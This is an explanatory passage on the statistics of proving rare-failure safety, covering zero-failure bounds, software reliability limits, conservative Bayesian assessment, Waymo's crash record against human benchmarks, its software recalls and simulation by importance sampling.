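If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases of a serious harm, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The trial would still find no cases about 74 percent of the time, and a product that reached a million people would harm about 100 of them. The limit is also weaker for any smaller group. If 150 of the 3,000 patients were over 80, the trial would show only that the rate in that group is below 2 percent.

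According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance tells companies to use this rule for some side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on sale, although this can make a side effect look more common than it is. The rule is less useful for harms that also have other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the rule would have given an upper limit of 2.4 cases per 1,000 patients. But the investigators expected about 16 cases in such a group, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

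### Driving to a safety claim

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car's rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

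without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, although later fleets have driven far more.

Any death during the test increases the distance required. With one death, the 2.996 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the distance rises to 435 million miles. With ten deaths, it rises to about 1.56 billion miles. The company also has to choose its rule in advance. Suppose it plans for 275 million miles, has one death on the way and then asks to continue to 435 million. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then have two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

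A company may want to know the death rate rather than an upper limit on it. The random error in a count of $x$ deaths is roughly $\sqrt{x}$, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence, requires counting $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

A claim to be 20 percent better than human drivers is harder still. If $H$ is the human rate and the car's true rate is lower by a fraction $A$, the distance needed is

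$$n = \frac{(1-A)\,(1.645 + z)^2}{A^2 H}$$

The 1.645 gives 95 percent confidence, and $z$ depends on how sure the company wants to be that a better car will pass. With $z = 0$ the required distance is 5 billion miles, but a car that is 20 percent better would fail half the time by chance. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing, $z$ must be 0.842, and the distance rises to 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Because $A$ is squared in the formula, smaller improvements take far more driving to show, and an improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

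Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths:

| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
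| 20 percent better than humans (80 percent chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A low crash rate is therefore much easier to establish than a low death rate, but it is only indirect evidence about deaths. A car could avoid many minor collisions and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at high speed.

Even these distances are too short, because the calculation treats the human rate as known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 percent of crashes go unreported. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of its test could be worse than them by the end. The task would be easier if the public accepted a car that might be slightly worse than human drivers. The Swedish screening trial used a margin of this kind, as it was designed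 to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more in interval cancers.

### One failure in a billion hours

For some aircraft functions, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The zero-failure bound then requires 3 billion hours without failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand machines running day and night. The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that failure rate, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

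Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion about testing in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which gives it a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

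Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs per second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input per day needs about 16 months. The exception does not cover flight controls, which handle at least ten inputs per second. An eye-screening program comes closer, because a clinic sees a few dozen patients a day and a computer can process thousands of stored photographs overnight. But experts must also determine the correct answer for each photograph, and they work much more slowly than the software.

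### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

During testing, developers usually run software until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extends the curve to estimate how reliable the latest version is, without testing that version from the beginning.

Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the failure rate by about four. For the ten-hour flight, with ten inputs per second, the rate has to fall below $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 repairs. But a fault has to be found before it can be repaired, and the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so finding it would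 take an average of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve continues far below any measured failure rate, which is doubtful.

Each further gain in reliability takes more testing because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and each repair improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini report that one command and control system's total testing time was 22 times its estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the repaired software for a long time without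 a failure.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about $3 \times (10^{-6})^2$, or 3 in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are difficult, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs may well fail on the same inputs for the same reason.

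Testing cannot show that such versions are independent enough. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably still produce no joint failure, and the engineers might credit the system with a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

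These results came from conventional software, which people can read. Very low failure rates are therefore hard to show by testing even when a system is not opaque, and explaining individual decisions would not remove that difficulty.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free period tells us about the next one. They treated the failure rate $\lambda$ as uncertain and used Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior (how likely each possible value was before the test) with the evidence from the test. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they gave every value of $\lambda$ equal weight. After a time $t_0$ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time $t$ is then

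$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure.

This agrees with the zero-failure bound, although it sounds much less reassuring. Under the same prior, 275 million miles without a death give a 95 percent probability that the car's death rate is below that of human drivers. They also give an even chance of at least one death in the next 275 million miles, because a somewhat lower rate still produces deaths over that distance. A regulator needs the first figure to compare the car with human drivers and the second to know what to expect once the car is on sale.

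Littlewood and Strigini admit that giving every failure rate equal weight is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. So they also calculated how confident an observer would need to be before the test. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the system is tested for only 1,000 hours without failing. In one of their examples, an observer convinced by the test must have started out giving the system a 45.8 percent chance of surviving the million hours, which the test raised only to 50 percent.

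Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) argues that nobody can justify such a strong belief in advance, since even the best software he knew of had about one defect per 25,000 lines of code. He describes the two 1993 results as a hard mathematical limit and concludes that statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours. However, Littlewood and Strigini say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they never proposed a fixed number. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment classified outputs correctly.

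Designers can also require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Running 30,000 representative demands without failure would support a claim at that limit, and a test of that size is feasible.

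### How prior evidence shortens a test

Suppose that, before any road tests, engineers are 90 percent sure that a driverless car's death rate is a hundredth of the human rate. They might have good reason if a simple emergency system, which they can verify by conventional methods, stops the car when its neural network goes wrong. They assign the other 10 percent to the possibility that the car is only as safe as human drivers. It then drives 69 million miles without a death. A car that met the goal would do this 99 percent of the time, and a car that only matched human drivers would do it 47 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem,

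$$P(\text{goal met} \mid \text{no deaths}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.99}{0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.47} \approx 0.95$$

The engineers have reached 95 percent confidence with a quarter of the 275 million miles. Much of that confidence comes from their prior evidence, and a sceptic will ask whether the evidence is strong enough to justify it.

The answer also depends on what the engineers assumed about a car that missed the goal. Suppose they had assigned the 10 percent to a car a thousand times as deadly as human drivers. Such a car would probably kill someone within 69,000 miles, so 69,000 miles without a death would have been enough to make them 95 percent sure. They would have needed a thousandth of the testing, even though they were still 90 percent sure at the start. If their assumption about the remaining 10 percent was wrong, the road test would not show it.

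Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed, removes this freedom. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for only the part of the prior that she can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

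When the test has no failures, the worst prior places the 90 percent exactly at the goal and the other 10 percent at the edge of the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, where clean miles count least against it. The example of 69 million miles used these values, so it already gives the conservative answer. If $\theta$ is the prior confidence in the goal $\epsilon$, and the assessor wants confidence $c$ that the rate is below $p$, the distance needed is

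$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

This gives 69 million miles with 90 percent prior confidence, 273 million with 50 percent, and 476 million with 10 percent. The 50 percent figure is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's. The assessor cannot claim a rate better than the goal, however far the car drives, because she has no prior evidence about how much better the rate might be.

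The method requires much more testing after a failure. Suppose the claim is a death rate of 0.41 per 100 million miles, well below the human rate, and prior confidence in it is 90 percent. Supporting the claim takes about 190 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one. Two standard priors would require about a billion miles after one death. The conservative requirement is higher because the 90 percent might refer to a car so safe that only a freak mechanical failure could kill anyone, and one death is strong evidence against such a car. Relying on high prior confidence to shorten a test therefore risks a much longer test if a failure occurs.

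Conservative Bayesian inference takes the 90 percent as given. An assessor might justify it from past projects, but Littlewood and Strigini show how many she would need. If she starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed in all of $n$ past projects, she should expect the next one to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To reach 90 percent, she needs eight successes and no failures, in projects similar enough to count. A project counts as a success only if the finished system met its very low failure rate, and few projects have run long enough to show that. Opacity makes the 90 percent harder to justify because, as Zhao and colleagues note, machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance before a test.

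The worst case for one question may not be the worst case for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that gives the least confidence in a bound can be too optimistic about the expected failure rate. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore works out a separate worst case for the probability that a system will run without failure.

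That probability matters when a company introduces its cars gradually. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with limited use, for which it can already make a conservative prediction, and expands as the record of safe driving grows. The company does not try to prove a car safe for its whole working life before launch. Starting with limited use keeps the early risk small, but the first passengers and pedestrians still face some risk that the tests have not ruled out.

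### What the numbers assume

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. A screening trial that photographs both eyes of 1,500 patients produces 3,000 photographs, but if the software tends to fail on both eyes or neither, they amount to only about 1,500 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. Driving has the same problem, because a million miles around one neighbourhood include many nearly identical situations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases. In this version, the assessor also states how confident she is that one failure makes the next more likely or less likely.

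The system must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. A company that updates its cars every month would never finish a 12-year test, so Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old version's record it can still use. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs 19 million miles of its own, and if they are 80 percent sure, it needs 170 million.

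The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city, because the test conditions must represent the conditions of use. For example, a bound on the failure rate from tests on sunny streets doesn't apply to driving in snow, however many miles support it.

Finally, the bound assumes that every failure is noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and how long they followed the patients. If the investigators would have detected only a fraction $d$ of the failures, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(dn)$. Suppose a clinic screens 3,000 patients and hears of no harm, but would hear of only one case in five, because the other patients go elsewhere or lose their sight years later. The clinic can conclude only that the rate of harm is below 1 in 200.

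Test cars usually have a safety driver, who may take over before a failure becomes a crash. Engineers then have to work out from the recordings what the car would have done, and their answer depends on how they model the other road users. A car's safety monitor can also fail, either by intervening when there is no danger or by not intervening when there is. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims from a log that doesn't record the type of each failure, even when they try to interpret it cautiously.

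## What the road record of driverless cars shows

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest road record in the United States that outsiders can compare with human driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's published safety data. In late November those data still ended in June, but the fleet has probably driven much further since. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that it adds about 50 million miles every quarter.

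Nobody assigned these journeys at random to Waymo or to a human driver, so the record is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size. Its value therefore depends on how fair the human benchmark is. The last two columns of this table cover the full 271.3 million miles and follow from Waymo's percentages:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
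|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the difference from the benchmark of 58 is too large for chance to explain. The 95 percent interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the benchmark. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report classifying it that way, so the count may leave out some recent cases, but even twice as many would be far below 58.

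The percentages for single cities are harder to interpret because the human benchmark differs between cities. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix, but their crash rate was slightly higher in San Francisco, at 0.67 per million miles against 0.56. The percentage reduction was larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark was 6.71 there and only 1.95 in Phoenix.

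### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with state police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes, and divide by the miles that all vehicles drove. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles, and the second rate is the right comparison for a single company's fleet. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a benchmark that counted crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

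Police records also miss many crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that drivers do not report 32 percent of injury crashes. Correcting for this multiplies the benchmark by $1/0.68$, or 1.47. Waymo applies the correction to injury crashes in general, but not to serious-injury crashes or crashes that deploy airbags. The 32 percent is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but even without the correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower.

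The next adjustment is for the streets the cars use. If human drivers in a city have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight in the centre, and do 90 percent of their driving in the suburbs, they average 2.6. If a taxi fleet does half its driving in the centre, human drivers on the same routes would average 5, which is the fair benchmark. Waymo's researchers therefore weight the human crash rate in each small area by the distance its cars drive there. Human drivers also crash more often late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

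Finally, the benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had too few miles for a comparison. The results therefore apply only to surface streets.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. It reflects how people drive now, so it is the right comparison for estimating whether replacing them with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries. A sober, attentive driver is a stricter standard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by using newer cars as a second benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 percent fewer than cars of all ages.

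### The insurers' study

Waymo chose most of these methods itself, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger carried one out in *Rise of the machines* (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They have submitted the study to a journal, and the July 2026 version is a preprint.

The researchers removed from the driverless total any crash that people would not normally report, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. Companies have had to notify NHTSA of very minor incidents, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then reduced these to 736 by excluding incidents that were not really crashes, did not happen on a public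 road or happened while a person was driving, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to use.

The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and well-known brands. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag opened. They judged a report unlikely if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the rest by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups against the companies. Of these 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

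Such judgements are subjective, but the researchers checked them against signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs for 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of the rest. This suggests the judgements were sensible and, if anything, slightly harsh on the companies.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
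|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95 percent interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 percent. The Austin result means very little because it rests on only two crashes, about as many as human drivers would have had in that distance. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by the company's own figures they had 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

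For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area as their benchmark, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. The researchers put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets. Even compared with the lower rate, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer injury crashes.

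Over all four cities, Teoh and colleagues found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent, although the two methods handle unreported crashes in opposite ways. The methods are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage and its own crash reports. One reason for the low injury rate is that nobody was inside 31 of the 64 cars that crashed. This cannot be the main reason, because Waymo's figures show a similar reduction in crashes that opened an airbag, and a Waymo car's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

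The study is too small to settle most questions about particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front of them twice, 91 percent less often than human drivers did, a statistically significant difference. But they had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, and the confidence interval runs from 62 percent fewer to 269 percent more. Over the larger mileage up to June 2026, Waymo reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

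Teoh and colleagues criticize the federal data. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and among the companies in the study, only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Companies can black out their crash descriptions, sometimes completely. The records do not show whether a remote worker steered the car or only gave it advice. Since June 2025, the damage threshold for reports has been closer to the one for human drivers, but someone still has to read every description, which the researchers call unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

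### Deaths

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over Waymo's mileage would bring about three:

$$271.3 \text{ million} \times \frac{1.09}{100 \text{ million}} \approx 2.96$$

A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 5.2 percent chance ($e^{-2.96}$) of causing no deaths over the recorded distance. So even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. By the zero-failure bound, that would take 275 million miles without a death.

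Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a driverless car in the reports to the end of 2024, but at least two people have since died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. If these are the only two deaths, the count is unremarkable, since a fleet with the national death rate for human drivers would have two or fewer 43 percent of the time.

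But 1.09 is a poor benchmark for such crashes, because it is a rate of people killed per mile, and a fatal crash often involves several vehicles. The study for the IIHS counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about six of Waymo's cars to have been in fatal crashes, and the chance of two or fewer is about 6 percent. This rough calculation is encouraging but still doesn't meet the usual standard of evidence. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths.

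Waymo did not obviously cause either death, since other drivers ran into its cars. Both deaths still belong in the count because the human benchmark also includes drivers whom someone else hit, and excluding blameless crashes for Waymo alone would bias the comparison. A car can also contribute to a crash without being legally at fault, for example by braking for no reason in front of a motorcycle. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes.

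A regulator may also need to look beyond who was at fault in a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Even if a court decided that the car could not have stopped in time, a regulator would want to know whether it should have been driving more slowly.

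Counting the crashes a car was involved in also misses some harm. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone claims the car contributed, because police data do not include untouched vehicles. If a cyclist swerves around a badly stopped Waymo and a van hits her, her injury does not appear in the comparison.

### Successive software versions

Waymo changed its software many times over the 271.3 million miles, so the record combines results from many versions. The company pools them because smaller samples would make real differences harder to detect, and notes that researchers have long pooled several makers' braking systems in the same way. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but less so for judging next month's software, which may have a fault that no earlier version had.

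NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software release, dated 20 August 2025, that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Tens of millions of earlier miles showed no sign of this fault because the release introduced it.

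### Failures that recur

Waymo's engineers found in October why its cars were illegally passing school buses, and finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its updated cars did better around school buses than human drivers. But Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update. In all, the district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

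A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the violations came after Waymo had declared the repair complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The original diagnosis, even if right, was evidently incomplete. Waymo could explain in detail why its cars had passed the buses, but only further driving could show whether the repair worked.

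Waymo's cars also had trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April 2026, five of them on the same day, when cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, and the company paused freeway driving. It attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

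Despite the repair, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Waymo as saying that the construction-zone events involved no injuries or collisions.

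Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the repair. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A separate recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road.

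All of this is consistent with the good averages. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports both the ban and the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The published comparison excludes freeways, so its results would be the same however often the cars drove into freeway construction zones.

### Whether a good average excuses a repeated hazard

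Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated cars, argues that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough if a car keeps making a dangerous mistake that a competent driver would avoid. The law already treats people and ordinary cars this way. A driver who passes a stopped school bus can be fined even after 20 years without a crash, and a manufacturer has to recall a model whose airbags can explode, even if few people die in it.

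Statistics also support his view. If one in every 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus hit a child, the chance of no collision in the 25 violations that the two cities' schools recorded would be $0.999^{25}$, or 97.5 percent. The absence of collisions is almost no evidence, then, that the fault was harmless. Every car also runs the same software, so many cars can make the same mistake. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars made the mistake on the same day. A fault that hardly affects the average today could injure many people if the fleet grows tenfold or meets conditions that trigger the fault more often.

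Someone who judges safety by average rates can reply that a hazard matters because of the injuries it causes, and that taking the cars off the road would cause injuries too. At the rates in Waymo's data, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If people drove 50 million of the cars' miles over a quarter, there would be about 155 more injury crashes. People also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. If the cars passed school buses illegally less often than people do, banning the cars would put more children at risk.

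This reply is a good argument against banning the whole fleet over one fault, but not against keeping the cars out of situations where the fault is dangerous. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools only at drop-off and pick-up times, and California let the cars stay on surface streets, where the evidence for them is strongest. Such limits preserve most of the reduction in crashes. The reply also depends on how Waymo compares with human drivers on the particular hazard. Readers cannot check this from NHTSA's recall report, which does not give the rate of illegal passes for either.

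### Evidence that came after launch

This evidence became available only after the cars were sharing the road with the public. By the end of 2022, when Waymo was already operating in Phoenix and San Francisco, its cars had driven only about 850,000 miles without a human driver. Teoh and colleagues count no injury crashes in that distance. Human drivers would have had about one, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had none about a third of the time. The road record could not justify the launch, and the company says it bases each release on a separate safety case.

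Outsiders also learned of some faults only through publicity. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school-bus event on 22 September 2025, but NHTSA did not begin its investigation until October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt for the investigation. A television station in Atlanta had broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. A regulator who relied on crash statistics would have missed illegal passes that caused no crash.

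Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had far less evidence of safety when it claimed in 2023 that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. That October, another car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not fully report the dragging to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company stopped driverless service everywhere, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the following year.

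Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have been reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They could not tell whether that was better or worse than human driving, because Cruise had not published the mileage they needed. Waymo chose to publish its mileage, so its good record is evidence about Waymo, not about driverless cars in general. A company with a bad record has a strong incentive to keep its mileage private, and federal rules still allow it to.

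## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Most of the evidence for Waymo's safety came after its cars were carrying passengers. Simulation lets a company look for crashes before launch. A program generates a road and its traffic, and the car's software drives through them without putting anyone at risk. Thousands of computers can run such tests at once, but if they simulate ordinary traffic at random, nearly all of the computing is wasted on runs in which nothing goes wrong.

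Suppose a car crashes in one of every million simulated runs, so that $p = 10^{-6}$. As with road deaths, the random error in a count of crashes is roughly the square root of the count. To estimate the crash rate with a typical error of 10 percent, engineers therefore need about 100 crashes, which takes 100 million runs. To be 95 percent confident of coming within 10 percent, they need 384 million runs. For the rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour that Sifakis names for critical tasks, an estimate with a typical error of 10 percent would take 10 billion simulated hours.

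### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulator and then corrects the result. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a run $x$ in natural traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered traffic. Engineers run $n$ tests in the altered traffic, weight each one by $P(x)/q(x)$, and add up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

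Here $C(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in a crash and 0 if it did not.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, and the car crashes in one of every 100 such runs and never otherwise. The car's true crash rate is then one in a million. The engineers change the simulator so that someone cuts in during half of all runs. In 20,000 runs, they see about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. They weight each crash by the true cut-in rate divided by the simulated rate, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 20{,}000 = 10^{-6}$. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

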